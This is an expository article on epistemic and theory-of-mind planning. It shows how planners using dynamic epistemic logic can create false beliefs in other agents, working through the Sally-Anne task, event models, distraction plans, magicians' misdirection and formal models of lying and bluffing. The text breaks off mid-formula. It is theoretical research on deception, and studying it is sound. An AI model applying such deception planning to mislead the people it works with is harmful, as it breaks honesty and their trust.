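# Planning to Create False Beliefs: Lying and Deceptive Action in Epistemic and Theory-of-Mind Planning

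## Beliefs, false beliefs and plans

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. In epistemic planning, the goal can involve what agents know or believe, as well as what is true. An epistemic planner can look for a way to inform someone, keep a secret from them, or make them believe something false. The usual mathematical tool is dynamic epistemic logic, a family of logics that describe how actions change knowledge and belief. In theory-of-mind planning, a planner chooses its actions by modelling what other agents believe, want and will do. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others.

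The standard example comes from developmental psychology. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, acted this out with two dolls and asked children where Sally would look for the marble when she came back. Of 27 typically developing preschool children, 23 pointed to the basket, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome, while 16 of 20 autistic children pointed to where the marble really was. Every child could say where the marble was now and where it had been at the start, so memory did not explain the wrong answers.

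The child in this test only watches what happens. Suppose instead that the marble is still in the basket, Sally is standing beside it, and Anne wants her to look in the wrong place. If Anne moves the marble to the box now, Sally will see it and look in the box. If Anne only gets Sally out of the room, Sally will come back with a true belief. Anne has to get Sally out first and then move the marble, so she must work out beforehand what Sally will and won't have seen. *Seeing is Believing*, Bolander's formal treatment of the Sally-Anne story, distinguishes analysing a false belief, which is the child's task, from synthesising one, as when Anne asks Sally to go outside and moves the marble while she is gone.

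Psychologists studying false belief looked at deceivers from the start. In Wimmer and Perner's original 1983 experiment, whose abstract is reprinted on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, a protagonist leaves an object at x and doesn't see it moved to y. The experimenters asked children where he would send an antagonist he wanted to deceive, and where he would send a friend. Children who had understood his false belief correctly answered 85% of the time that he would send the friend to x and the antagonist to y. Because the object is actually at y, his attempt at deception would lead the antagonist straight to it. A plan to deceive depends on the planner's own beliefs, which can also be wrong. *Small-scale deceit* (1989) had 50 children between two and a half and five play the deceiver in a hide-and-seek board game, and presented its results as evidence against the view that children under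 about four lack the understanding needed to deceive.

### From facts to beliefs in the goal

A classical planning problem consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. A state is a list of the facts that hold. Each action has a precondition, which must hold before the action can be carried out, and effects, which add facts to the list or delete them. A plan is a finite sequence of actions in which each action's precondition holds when it is carried out and the goal holds at the end. Bolander (2017), in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, gives the example of a father who has to collect his daughter's birthday present. He goes to the post office, picks up the present, goes home and wraps it. Finding such a plan can be hard, because the number of possible states doubles with each additional fact that may be true or false, but the problem doesn't represent anyone's mental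 states.

If the goal also requires that the daughter not know her father has the present, he has to wrap it at the post office when she is at home. He ends up with the wrapped present wherever he wraps it, so a list of physical facts cannot distinguish the plan that keeps the secret from the plan that spoils it. The planner's states have to include what the daughter knows.

Deception requires more than secrecy. The father only needs his daughter not to know, but Anne wants Sally to believe the marble is in the basket when it is in the box. In Bolander's description of Anne's plan, the stated goal is only that Sally does not know where the marble is, which would also be met if Sally were merely unsure. To tell these goals apart, a planner needs a representation that distinguishes ignorance from false belief.

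### A hidden coin and two worlds

A coin is under a cup, tails up. Agent A has looked and seen tails, but agent B has not looked. The drawing has two possible worlds. In T, the actual world, the coin is tails up, and in H it is heads up. Arrows run from each world to the worlds that an agent in it would consider possible.

```
   loop: A, B                     loop: A, B
   T (tails, actual)  <--- B --->  H (heads)
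```

Logicians call this a pointed Kripke model, or an epistemic state. It consists of a set of worlds, a list of the facts true in each, a set of arrows for each agent (the accessibility relation) and a mark on the actual world. Belief then has an exact definition. Agent a believes p at a world w, written B_a p, when p is true in every world that a's arrows reach from w:

(M, w) ⊨ B_a p if and only if (M, v) ⊨ p for every v such that w R_a v

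Here M is the model and R_a is the set of a's arrows. In formulas, a and b stand for agents A and B, h means "the coin shows heads", and ¬h means "it does not". At T, A's only arrow is the loop back to T, so A believes the coin shows tails, written B_a ¬h. B's arrows lead to both worlds, so B is ignorant, believing neither h nor ¬h.

B still has some true beliefs. A's arrow is a loop in both worlds, so A is right about the coin whichever way it lies. B therefore believes that either A believes heads or A believes tails, but has no idea which. *The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language* (Burigana and Fabiano, 2026) writes this as "knows whether", so A knows whether the coin shows heads and B does not. The drawing needs A's loop at H, even though H isn't actual and A has already ruled it out, because that loop represents what B thinks A might believe.

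We can make B mistaken by removing B's loop at T and B's arrow from H to T, so that B's two remaining arrows both end at H. Then ¬h ∧ B_b h holds at T, meaning that the coin shows tails but B believes it shows heads. This false belief is first-order because it is about the coin itself.

B's arrow leads from T to H, and A's arrow from H loops back to H, so B now believes that A believes heads, B_b B_a h. This is a second-order belief, meaning a belief about another agent's belief, and it is also false, because A saw tails. If A's arrow from H led to T instead, B would believe that the coin shows heads and that A believes it shows tails. B would then be wrong about the coin but right about A's belief, and would think that A was the one who was mistaken.

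| B's condition | B's arrows lead to | A's arrow from H leads to | B on the coin | B on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | T and H | H | no view | A knows which side is up (true) |
| Mistaken about the coin only | H | T | heads (false) | A believes tails (true) |
| Mistaken about the coin and about A | H | H | heads (false) | A believes heads (false) |

Two worlds are too few to represent the remaining combination, in which B is right about the coin but wrong about A's beliefs. If B believes tails and T is the only tails world, B's arrow from T can only loop back to T, so B is also right about A's beliefs. The model needs a second tails world, reached by B's arrow from T, in which A's arrow leads to H.

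The chocolate task, another test from the psychology literature, has this three-world structure. John puts a chocolate bar in a drawer and leaves the room. Mary moves it to a box, unaware that John is watching through the window. Both correctly believe that the chocolate is in the box, but Mary believes that John believes it is in the drawer. Bolander uses "second-order false belief" only for cases like this, in which a statement is false and everybody believes it is false, but one agent believes that another believes it. The looser sense used for the coin covers any false belief about a belief. Both kinds matter to a deceiver, who can wrongly believe that a trick worked, as Mary does if she moved the chocolate to fool John.

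### Why knowledge is the wrong notion

Much of epistemic logic is about knowledge, and it uses the same drawings with stricter rules for the arrows. In S5, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) describes as the common logic of knowledge, each agent's arrows form an equivalence relation. This means that every world has an arrow to itself, every arrow has a matching arrow in the opposite direction, and if one arrow leads from a first world to a second and another from the second to a third, there is also an arrow from the first to the third.

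S5 rules out false beliefs because it requires a loop at every world. For B to falsely believe heads at T, a tails world, all of B's arrows from T must end in heads worlds, but the loop at T ends at T itself. In symbols, S5 makes K_b p → p valid (K for "knows"), so ¬p ∧ K_b p can never be true. An S5 agent always considers the actual world possible, so a deceiver can leave it uncertain but cannot give it a false belief.

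*Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems* (Bolander and Andersen, 2011), an early paper in the field, uses equivalence relations throughout. It changes the Sally-Anne story so that everyone is aware Anne might move the marble once Sally has gone. In the final state, Sally does not know whether the marble is in the basket, so she would go and check. In the psychology experiment, Sally is sure the marble is still in the basket and goes to the wrong container. S5 models, which require equivalence relations, cannot represent this false belief.

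A theory of deception therefore has to drop the truth condition. The usual replacement is KD45, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as the common logic of belief. K stands for the principle that agents believe whatever follows from their beliefs, B_a(p → q) → (B_a p → B_a q). This principle holds in every Kripke model, but it strongly idealises real people. D, 4 and 5 stand for conditions on the arrows.

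| Condition | In words | In symbols | On the arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, consistency | Nobody believes both p and not p | B_a p → ¬B_a ¬p | At least one arrow leaves every world |
| 4, positive introspection | Agents believe that they believe what they believe | B_a p → B_a B_a p | If w leads to v and v leads to u, then w leads to u |
| 5, negative introspection | Agents who lack a belief believe that they lack it | ¬B_a p → B_a ¬B_a p | If w leads to v and to u, then v leads to u |

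Adding the truth condition to these gives S5 again. In the coin drawing, B is mistaken but still meets all three conditions, because B's beliefs are consistent and B has perfect insight into them. B's arrow at H, the world B takes for the real one, loops back to H, so B cannot tell the false belief from knowledge.

Not everyone requires all of these conditions. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book founded epistemic logic, modelled belief in the same way as knowledge but without requiring a loop from each world to itself. He did not require negative introspection for either. Bolander follows Hintikka and requires only consistency and positive introspection for belief.

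The choice of logic affects which beliefs a deceiver can create. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) compares K, KD, KD45 and S5 to isolate the effect of each condition, and calls a formula unbelievable if no agent in the given class of models can believe it. Under KD45, "the coin does not show heads, but I believe it does" is unbelievable. An agent who believed it would believe ¬h and also believe that it believes h. By negative introspection and consistency, the agent would then believe h, which contradicts its belief in ¬h. So B can be wrong about the coin but can't believe "I am wrong about the coin", and a planner given that belief as a goal will find no plan.

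The deceiver's own state of mind also has to be modeled with belief instead of knowledge. While planning, A has to believe that the coin shows tails and that B believes it shows heads: B_a ¬h ∧ B_a B_b h. If A knows that B knows p, then p is true and A knows it too. If belief worked the same way, A would also have to believe that the coin shows heads, which contradicts A's belief that it shows tails. Bolander shows that the reverse rule, under which an agent assumes that everyone shares its beliefs, also leads to a contradiction, because A would have to think that B believes both heads and tails. The sixteen autistic children who pointed to the marble's real position answered as that rule predicts.

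The same requirement applies when the aim is to correct a false belief. In *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025), an explanation is the smallest change to an agent's beliefs after which the agent would accept that a plan works. In one example, the agent wrongly believes that an object is not metal, and the explanation replaces that belief with the true one. This formalism, too, can represent the error only because it does not require everything an agent "knows" to be true.

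### Where epistemic planning came from

In 2002, van der Hoek and Wooldridge were planning for goals about knowledge, but their method needed the complete, finite set of states in advance. Most later work builds on planning with dynamic epistemic logic, which two groups proposed independently. Löwe, Pacuit and Witzel proposed it in a 2010 technical report, and Bolander and Andersen published their version in 2011 under the name "epistemic planning".

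Bolander and Andersen extended classical planning by replacing the initial state with an epistemic state, each action with an event model (a description of the action as each agent perceives it), and the goal with a formula about facts and knowledge. Classical planning is the special case with one agent and a single world. They also let the planner be one of the agents in the model. The model then marks every world the planner considers possible, and a plan must achieve the goal in all of them.

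Neither of the two founding papers could express Anne's trick. Löwe, Pacuit and Witzel allowed any arrows, so their agents could be mistaken, but their actions changed only what agents believed and so could not move a marble. Bolander and Andersen's actions could move marbles, but their agents were never wrong. They expected both accounts to extend without much trouble and left belief to future work, warning that realistic planning would also have to deal with how agents revise beliefs that turn out to be false. In 2014, Bolander first presented a Sally-Anne model in which the marble moves and Sally is mistaken.

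In January 2014, the seminar *Planning with epistemic goals* at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, brought together planners and logicians, whose fields its organisers described as relatively separate until then. A follow-up in 2017 added researchers in knowledge representation. For years afterwards, each planning program still handled its own fragment of the logic and often had its own input language, which made results hard to compare. Burigana and Fabiano wrote their common language to fix this, and it is the official language of the epistemic planning track at the 2026 International Planning Competition. Its definition of an epistemic state puts no conditions on the arrows, so competitors can describe a deceived agent as easily as an ignorant one.

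## How an action leaves someone with a false belief

When Anne moves the marble, she knows what she is doing, while Sally, who is outside, believes that nothing has happened. Dynamic epistemic logic represents the difference with an event model, a description of one action as each agent perceives it. An event model looks like an epistemic state with events in place of worlds, and it has four parts:

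- E is a finite set of events, with a mark on the one that actually happens.
- pre gives each event a precondition, a formula that must be true in a world for the event to happen there.
- post gives each event its effects, meaning the facts it makes true or false.
- Q gives each agent a set of arrows. An arrow from e to f for agent a, written e Q_a f, means that when e happens, a thinks f may be happening.

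The logicians Baltag, Moss and Solecki introduced event models in 1998, and a variant from the mid-2000s added the effects on facts.

The product update takes the epistemic state before the action, with actual world w0, and an event model with actual event e0, and computes the state after the action:

Worlds: W′ = {(w, e) : (M, w) ⊨ pre(e)}

Arrows: (w, e) R′_a (v, f) if and only if w R_a v and e Q_a f

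Facts: p is true at (w, e) if and only if post(e) makes p true, or p is true at w and post(e) does not make p false

A pair (w, e) stands for the possibility that w was the case and then e happened. The new actual world is (w0, e0). The rule for arrows lets agent a consider (v, f) possible at (w, e) only if a already considered v possible at w and now thinks that f may be happening. The update can copy or drop an agent's old arrows, but it never connects two worlds that had no arrow between them.

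### Anne moves the marble

Bolander applies these rules to Anne's move. Sally has put the marble in the basket and left the room. The state before the move has a single world, w, in which the marble is in the basket. Both agents have a loop at w, so both correctly believe that the marble is in the basket. The event model has two events.

| Event | Precondition | Effect | Anne's arrow leads to | Sally's arrow leads to |
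|---|---|---|---|---|
| moved (actual) | none | the marble is in the box, not the basket | moved | nothing happened |
| nothing happened | none | none | nothing happened | nothing happened |

Neither event has a precondition, so both can happen in w, and the new state has two worlds. The marble is in the box in (w, moved) and still in the basket in (w, nothing happened).

Both agents had a loop at w, so the event model's arrows alone determine the new ones. Anne's only arrows are a loop at each new world. Sally has just two arrows, one from (w, moved) to (w, nothing happened) and a loop at (w, nothing happened). She has no loop at (w, moved) because she has none at the event "moved".

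```
   loop: Anne                        loop: Anne, Sally
   (w, moved)  ------ Sally ----->  (w, nothing happened)
   box (actual)                      basket
```

At the actual world, the marble is in the box, Anne believes it is there, and Sally believes it is in the basket (box ∧ B_A box ∧ B_S basket). The same drawing also shows what each believes about the other's beliefs. Following Sally's arrow and then Anne's loop gives B_S B_A basket, so Sally believes that Anne thinks the marble is in the basket. Following Anne's loop and then Sally's arrow gives B_A B_S basket, so Anne correctly believes that her trick has made Sally think the marble is in the basket.

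Sally's belief about the marble is the one she had when she left. Anne made it false by changing the fact it was about.

This works only because Sally suspects nothing. If she also had an arrow from "moved" back to itself, she would consider both containers possible and end up ignorant instead of mistaken. She ends up ignorant in Bolander and Andersen's version of the story. Bolander grants that Sally might suspect Anne of taking the marble if she knew Anne wanted it, but leaves this out because the psychological test does too.

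### A secret that changes no facts

Anne had to move something, but an example in *Planning based on dynamic epistemic logic*, by Löwe, Pacuit and Witzel, produces a false belief without changing any physical fact. Two players, i and j, stand in front of a locked door that opens with either code 1 or code 2. Player i knows that code 1 is correct. Player j doesn't, but knows that i knows the code. Then j secretly learns that it is code 1.

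The event model has the same shape as Anne's. In the actual event, "learns", j has a loop, while i's only arrow leads to "nothing happened". But here "learns" has no effects, only the precondition that code 1 is correct, which gives j the information. The old state had two worlds, C1 and C2, one for each code. Combining them with the two events gives four pairs, but (C2, learns) drops out because code 1 is not correct in C2.

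```
   loop: j                 loop: i, j                       loop: i, j
   (C1, learns)  -- i -->  (C1, nothing happened)  <- j ->  (C2, nothing happened)
   (actual)
```

At the actual world, j's only arrow is the loop, so j now believes that code 1 is correct. Player i's arrow leads to the middle world, where j still considers both codes possible, so i believes that j does not know the code (B_i ¬B_j C1). This second-order belief is false, even though both players are right about the door. It was true until j learned the code, and i has had no reason to give it up. An agent who wants a rival to underestimate what it knows can achieve this just by learning something without being observed.

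### Making the arrows depend on who is watching

Bolander shows a flaw in the model of Anne's move by changing the story so that Sally stays in the room and watches Anne move the marble to the box. Anne's action should be the same as before, but the event model above has Sally's absence built into its arrows, so the update still leaves Sally believing that the marble is in the basket. A planner using this action would treat getting Sally out of the room as unnecessary.

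Bolander's remedy is the edge-conditioned event model, which attaches a condition to each arrow. Q_a(e, f) is now a formula, and the rule for arrows becomes:

(w, e) R′_a (v, f) if and only if w R_a v and (M, w) ⊨ Q_a(e, f)

In the event model for Anne's move, Sally's loop at "moved" has the condition "Sally sees Anne", and her arrow from "moved" to "nothing happened" has the condition "Sally does not see Anne". With this same model, Sally notices the move if she is in the room and believes that nothing happened if she is outside. Who sees whom is now a fact about the world that actions can change, like the position of the marble.

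Two general-purpose actions are then enough for the whole story. In the first, an agent makes something true, and everyone who sees that agent notices. The second changes who sees whom, and the agents who notice are those whose own view has changed. Bolander defends this last choice with the example of a husband and wife in the same room. The wife may notice everything her husband does without noticing the moment when he stops paying attention to her. Sally-Anne becomes a sequence of four steps:

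1. Sally puts the marble in the basket.
2. Sally and Anne stop seeing each other.
3. Anne puts the marble in the box.
4. Sally and Anne see each other again.

If Sally isn't sent out in the second step, she ends with a true belief. A planner can work this out itself, because sending Sally out is now an action with a definite effect, and that effect changes what a later action does.

The conditions can also handle mistakes about who is watching. In the chocolate task, John sees Mary in the actual world, but Mary's arrow leads to a world in which he does not. The update checks John's condition separately in each world, so he notices the move only in the actual one. Because Mary takes the other world to be real, she comes to believe that John still thinks the chocolate is in the drawer. Modelling this requires only the ordinary action in which Mary makes something true.

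Bolander proves that no ordinary event model with two events can produce this result when everybody starts out knowing where the chocolate is. The smallest model that works has three events, and the arrows between them copy those of the final state. A modeller would therefore have to know which false belief the action will cause before writing the action down.

Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl (2025), in *A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models*, prove that every edge-conditioned model has an ordinary equivalent, so edge-conditioned models do not make any new updates possible. The ordinary equivalent can be much larger, though, because it needs a separate event for every combination of observers. For Anne and Sally, the events are "moved while Sally sees", "moved while Sally does not see" and "nothing happened". Each further agent who may or may not be watching doubles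 the number of "moved" events. With n agents, including the one who acts, the total is 2^(n−1) + 1, so a group of ten needs 513 events where the edge-conditioned model needs two. Belardinelli and colleagues prove a similar result for an event that reveals one fact to n agents who may or may not be attending to it. The edge-conditioned model grows in proportion to n, but any ordinary equivalent has at least 2^n events.

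Agents in this logic can also notice only part of an event. In the running example, Ann reads a job applicant's CV and attends to the publications but not to the contributions to diversity, although she believes that she attends to everything. She therefore learns only about the publications. An agent who does not attend to something mistakes an event that includes it for one without it. Someone could therefore hide an action from Sally while she is in the room, as long as her attention is elsewhere.

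Dissing and Bolander (2020), in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, used a model of this kind to let a humanoid robot pass a range of false-belief tasks involving people. Neural networks turned the robot's sensor input into logical descriptions of the actions it observed.

### Distraction as a step in a plan

Researchers in planning reached a similar idea through action languages, in which a modeller writes short statements about actions instead of drawing event models. Baral, Gelfond and colleagues (2015), in *An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains*, introduce theirs with a story about three agents in a room with a locked box. The box contains a coin. Nobody knows which side is up, everybody knows that nobody knows, and only A has the key. A wants to learn which side is up and wants B to know that she has learned it, but she wants to keep this secret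 from C. Her plan has four steps:

1. Distract C, so that C stops looking at the box.
2. Signal to B to look at the box.
3. Open the box.
4. Peek inside.

The language sorts agents into three groups for each action. In *Modelling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning in ASP* (2020), fully observant agents are aware of the action and its outcome, partially observant agents are aware of the action but not its outcome, and oblivious agents do not know that the action took place. Agents are oblivious unless the modeller states otherwise. When A peeks, she is fully observant, B is partially observant and C is oblivious.

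In *Recent Improvements to Action Language mA\**, Son (2024) shows how a later version of the language, mA\*, builds the event model automatically from such statements. The model for peeking has three events: A sees heads, A sees tails, and nothing happened. B's arrows connect the first two, so B learns that A knows which side is up, but not which side it is. C's arrows lead from both of those events to "nothing happened", so C falsely believes that nothing happened. *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* (2025) calls mA\* the most widely accepted language of its kind.

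At the end of the plan, C still believes that nobody knows which side of the coin is up, which is no longer true. A's goal was only to keep a secret, but the plan deceived C because C started with a definite belief that nobody knew. If C had been unsure whether A had already looked in the box, the same plan would have left C unsure.

A has to distract C before peeking, since otherwise C would see her looking and realise that she knew. In this plan, A also distracts C before opening the box, so C goes on believing that it is shut. The distraction alone doesn't help A learn anything about the coin or give C a false belief about it. It is useful because C will fail to notice what A does later, so a planner has to search several steps ahead to find that benefit.

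mA\* handles a mistake about who is watching less well than Bolander's models do. In the version that Son starts from, the conditions for being an observer apply only to the actual world. John really is watching Mary through the window, so he counts as fully observant, and the update treats him as fully observant in the world that Mary imagines too. Mary would come to believe that John knows where the chocolate is. Son lists second-order false beliefs among the problems that recent changes to the language address.

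### When the deceived agent looks

Sally's false belief should last only until she looks in the basket, but the product update cannot represent her correcting it. Son shows why with a coin that lies heads up. B wrongly believes that it shows tails, so B's only arrow from the actual world leads to a tails world. When B looks at the coin, B should come to believe that it shows heads, which requires an arrow from the new actual world to a heads world. But the update can only copy old arrows, and B's only old arrow led to a tails world, which is incompatible with what B has just seen.

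B is left with no arrows, so there are no possible worlds to rule anything out, and B believes everything, including contradictions. Löwe and colleagues point out that the same would happen to player i if i discovered that j knew the code. Baral and colleagues exclude such cases, so in their language nobody can correct a false belief by looking.

Son's repair gives B a new loop when no old arrow survives. On its own, this change lets agents learn too much. In one test, C has a false belief about one fact and no view on the coin, and when A announces the truth about that fact, C also learns which side of the coin is up. A further change restores C's uncertainty by linking the worlds that received new loops, but Son then gives a case in which C loses a correct belief about the coin. A planner that relies on the plain product update can therefore predict that Sally will have a false belief,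 but not what she will believe after she checks.

### Seeing something that did not happen

Anne and A deceive by keeping someone from seeing something. A stage magician can instead show the audience something false. *Beyond the Spell* (Icard and Fervari, 2024) sets out a logic for this, and its main example is a conjuring trick called the French Drop. The magician holds a coin in her left hand and pretends to pass it to her right. The audience seems to see the coin change hands, but it is still hidden in her left palm.

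The logic adds two basic propositions for each agent b and fact p: o_b p means that b observes p, and o_b ¬p means that b observes that p is not the case. They cannot both be true, but both can be false, since b may not be looking. An observation can also be wrong, so o_b p can be true when p is false, as in an illusion.

Observing is also separate from believing. Someone may see a shape in the water without believing that it is a fish, and someone lost in thought at a window may see a car go by without forming any belief about it. Icard and Fervari call an observation epistemic when the agent also believes that it is making it, o_b p ∧ B_b o_b p. They reject the law that agents believe they observe whatever they observe, because observation and epistemic observation would then be the same. They also reject the law that agents are always right about what they observe, because it would make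 misdirection impossible.

Before the trick, the coin is in the magician's left hand, right hand, or neither. The magician sees which is the case, and the audience has no visual information. The fake pass is an event model with two events. In the actual event, the coin stays in the left hand, but the audience now observes it in the right hand and not in the left. In the second event, the coin really is in the right hand, and the magician and the audience both see it there. The audience's arrow leads from the actual event to the second, just as Sally's led from "moved" to "nothing happened".

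After the update, the coin is still in the left hand, but the audience observes and believes that it is in the right hand. Unlike Sally's error, which came from something she missed, the audience's error comes from something it saw. Plain belief operators would describe both errors in the same way.

The formalism otherwise uses ordinary event models, with a larger set of propositions. These can be used to describe a spectator who sees the coin move to the right hand but knows the trick and believes that the coin is still in the left. The action of showing something false does not produce such a spectator, because its arrows take the audience directly to a world where the coin really is in the right hand. Icard and Fervari assume that the magician succeeds and leave clumsy magicians to future work.

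At the end of Icard and Fervari's version, the magician opens her left hand and shows the coin. They report that the audience then has correct beliefs about it, but under the definitions as printed, this step has the problem that Son describes. After the fake pass, the audience considers only worlds in which the magician sees the coin in her right hand. The event that the audience perceives when she opens her left hand has a precondition that rules out those worlds. The audience then considers no worlds possible, so it believes that the coin is in the left hand only because it believes every statement. Icard and Fervari acknowledge that an update can have this effect in general and accept it as a limitation.

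The logic also distinguishes simulation, or presenting something false, from dissimulation, or hiding something true. The magician does both, since she hides the coin in her left palm while pretending to pass it. Icard and Fervari treat only the fake pass as an action. They define visual dissimulation, roughly, as a situation in which the magician observes p, the spectator observes the opposite, and truthfully showing p would correct the spectator's error. This definition fits a magician who leaves a mistake uncorrected better than one who actively hides a coin.

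### A creature that does not exist

A deceiver can also make someone believe in a person who doesn't exist. During the Second World War, the Allies invented a Captain William Martin for Operation Mincemeat. In *Changing Agents and Ascribing Beliefs in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Singh, Lodaya and Khemani (2022) take this as one motivation for a logic in which updates can add and remove agents. Their main example is *The Gruffalo*, a children's book by Julia Donaldson in which a mouse scares off a fox by inventing a monster that likes to eat foxes.

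The product update cannot represent the mouse's trick, again because it never creates arrows. The fox must come to believe in the gruffalo, an agent with beliefs of its own, so the gruffalo needs arrows in the worlds the fox considers possible. The update has no such arrows to copy, because nobody had thought of a gruffalo before.

Singh and colleagues define existence by means of arrows. An agent exists at a world if it has at least one arrow leaving that world. In symbols this is P_g ⊤, where P_g φ means that g considers φ possible and ⊤ is a formula that is always true. Their agent-update frames are event models with two extra kinds of arrow, one for adding agents and the other for deleting them. The new rule, the sum-product update, treats existing agents as the product update does, except that deletions remove arrows. A new agent gets its arrows in two ways:

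- The modeller can ascribe beliefs to it directly, by linking it to a world where they hold.
- It can inherit worlds from the observers of the event, meaning the agents who see the event for what it is.

Inheritance settles the many questions that a story leaves open, such as whether the gruffalo believes that grass is green. It also works for real newcomers. When a new warden arrives at a student dormitory where the guard believes p but the residents do not, the warden inherits the beliefs that the guard and residents share and has no view on p.

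The mouse's trick takes two events. In the actual event the mouse tells its story, and no gruffalo comes into being. The fox's arrow leads to an event that does add a gruffalo, along with the fact that it eats foxes. An owl elsewhere in the wood notices nothing. The resulting state satisfies

¬P_g ⊤ ∧ P_f P_g ⊤ ∧ B_m B_f P_g ⊤ ∧ ¬P_o P_g ⊤

where f, m and o are the fox, the mouse and the owl. The gruffalo does not exist, the fox considers it possible that it does, the mouse believes that the fox believes in it, and the owl does not consider it possible. The mouse then plays the same trick on the owl. The fox and the owl now both believe in the gruffalo, and neither is aware that the other does.

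Adding an eavesdropper takes only one more event. If the owl secretly overhears the mouse's first story, the actual event becomes one in which the owl recognizes the deception, while the mouse and the fox believe the owl noticed nothing. Singh and colleagues suggest that deceptions and eavesdroppers can be stacked to any depth in this way, but say the claim needs a more careful formal treatment.

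Their definition of existence treats an agent without arrows as nonexistent, so the logic must drop condition D, which gives every agent at least one arrow in every world. In Son's example, an agent without arrows was a person whose beliefs had broken down. In this logic, an agent that lost its last arrow through a contradiction would count as having ceased to exist. Inheritance can also make negative introspection fail, so that agents are no longer always right about which beliefs they lack.

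Later in the book the mouse meets a real gruffalo. The mouse says that the other animals are afraid of mice, and takes the gruffalo to see the fox. The fox runs away from the gruffalo, but the gruffalo thinks the fox is running from the mouse. After the same thing happens with the owl, the gruffalo runs away too. Singh and colleagues have to supply much of the reasoning here by hand. They add a proposition that if the fox and the owl feel threatened by the mouse, the gruffalo is threatened as well, and then mark each animal as threatened when it flees. Their event models contain no times or places and do not specify who performs an action, so the reader has to imagine the fox running away.

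## Lies and bluffs as actions

The mouse makes a fox believe in a gruffalo by lying. The fox hears the lie but mistakes it for an honest report, whereas Sally missed the action altogether. A model of a lie therefore has to include both the lie the speaker tells and the honest announcement the listener takes it for.

*On the Logic of Lying*, by van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, takes its definition of a lie from Augustine, who wrote a treatise on the subject in about 395. Augustine's liar "has one thing in his mind and utters another in words", and wants to deceive. A person can therefore lie by saying something true that they think is false, and someone who says something false in good faith may be rash but is not lying.

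Augustine also noticed that the listener in that last case is wrong about what the speaker believes. If p is true, A thinks it false, and A says p to B, then B ends up with a true belief about p but wrongly thinks that A believes p. B's only mistake is second-order: p ∧ B_b p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ B_b B_a p.

*The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) makes the first half of Augustine's definition a precondition and leaves out the wish to deceive. An agent a who announces φ does one of three things.

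| Announcement of φ | Precondition | With the coin under the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | B_a φ | A has seen tails and says "tails" |
| Lie | B_a ¬φ | A has seen tails and says "heads" |
| Bluff | ¬(B_a φ ∨ B_a ¬φ) | B has not looked and says "heads" |

If the speaker's beliefs are consistent, exactly one of the three preconditions holds. "Truthful" here means honest, so a truthful announcement can be false.

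Dictionaries define "bluff" more widely, as any pretence of believing something. Under that definition, the precondition would be ¬B_a φ, and every lie would be a bluff. Van Ditmarsch distinguishes lying from bluffing because people usually think it worse to say what you believe is false than to say what you have no view on. He also considers two stricter preconditions for lying, one requiring that the listener consider φ possible and a weaker one requiring only that the speaker believe the listener does. He rejects both because a liar often can't tell whether her story will be credible, and we still call it a lie if nobody believes it.

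### A liar outside the model

In the simplest case, the speaker is not one of the agents in the model. She knows which world is actual, so she is never mistaken or uncertain, and her truthful announcements are true and her lies false. Van Ditmarsch calls her God when she tells the truth and the devil when she lies, and points out that the devil cannot bluff.

Logicians had a standard way to model truthful announcements by an all-knowing outsider before anyone applied it to lies. Announcing φ deletes every world in which φ is false, along with the arrows to and from it. In the coin example, B has not looked at the coin. If the outsider truthfully announces "tails", H is deleted, which leaves B with a loop at T and a true belief.

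If the outsider now announces "heads", the rule deletes T, which is the actual world, so the remaining model no longer describes the real situation. Changing the details of the deletion would not help. If everyone's beliefs are correct at the start, every world has its loops, and the worlds that survive a deletion keep them, but a false belief requires a world without a loop.

The remedy is to delete arrows and leave the worlds alone. Gerbrandy and Groeneveld had proposed an update of this kind in 1997. After an announcement of φ, each agent i keeps only the arrows that end in a world where φ is true:

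w R′_i v if and only if w R_i v and (M, v) ⊨ φ

```
   before:  T (tails, actual)  <--- B --->  H (heads)     B has loops at T and H
   after:   T (tails, actual)  ---- B --->  H (heads)     B has a loop at H only
```

T is still the actual world, but B's only arrow from it now leads to H, so B believes the coin shows heads. For a true announcement, deleting arrows produces the same beliefs as deleting worlds. For example, if the outsider says "tails", H stays in the drawing, but none of B's arrows lead to it.

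One update therefore covers both the truth and the lie, which differ only in whether φ holds at the actual world. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues represent it as an event model with two events, a lie with precondition ¬φ and a true announcement with precondition φ. Everyone's arrows from both events lead to the true announcement. Sally's arrows had the same pattern when Anne moved the marble, except that they led to "nothing happened".

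Listeners under this rule accept whatever they hear. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove that the update leaves a listener believing everything, contradictions included, exactly when he already believed ¬φ. They present this as vindicating Hannah Arendt, who warned in 1967 that constant political lying destroys people's sense of what is real. The result matches her warning only loosely, because Arendt's citizens respond to years of lies by refusing to believe anything, whereas the listener in the logic believes everything after a single lie. Modelling a listener who resists what he hears requires a different rule.

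### When the liar is one of the agents

Most deceivers are agents in the scenario, with beliefs of their own. Logicians usually model "A truthfully announces p" as "an outsider truthfully announces that A believes p". They can't model "A lies that p" in the same way, as an outsider's lie that A believes p.

The coin example again includes A, who has seen tails. The outsider now falsely announces that A believes the coin shows heads. This is true at H and false at T, so the update deletes every arrow that ends in T. This removes the right arrows for B, but it also removes A's loop at T, which was her only arrow there. She no longer considers any world possible, so she believes everything, including her own lie.

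Van Ditmarsch therefore gives the speaker and the listener separate rules. When a announces φ to b:

w R′_a v if and only if w R_a v

w R′_b v if and only if w R_b v and (M, v) ⊨ B_a φ

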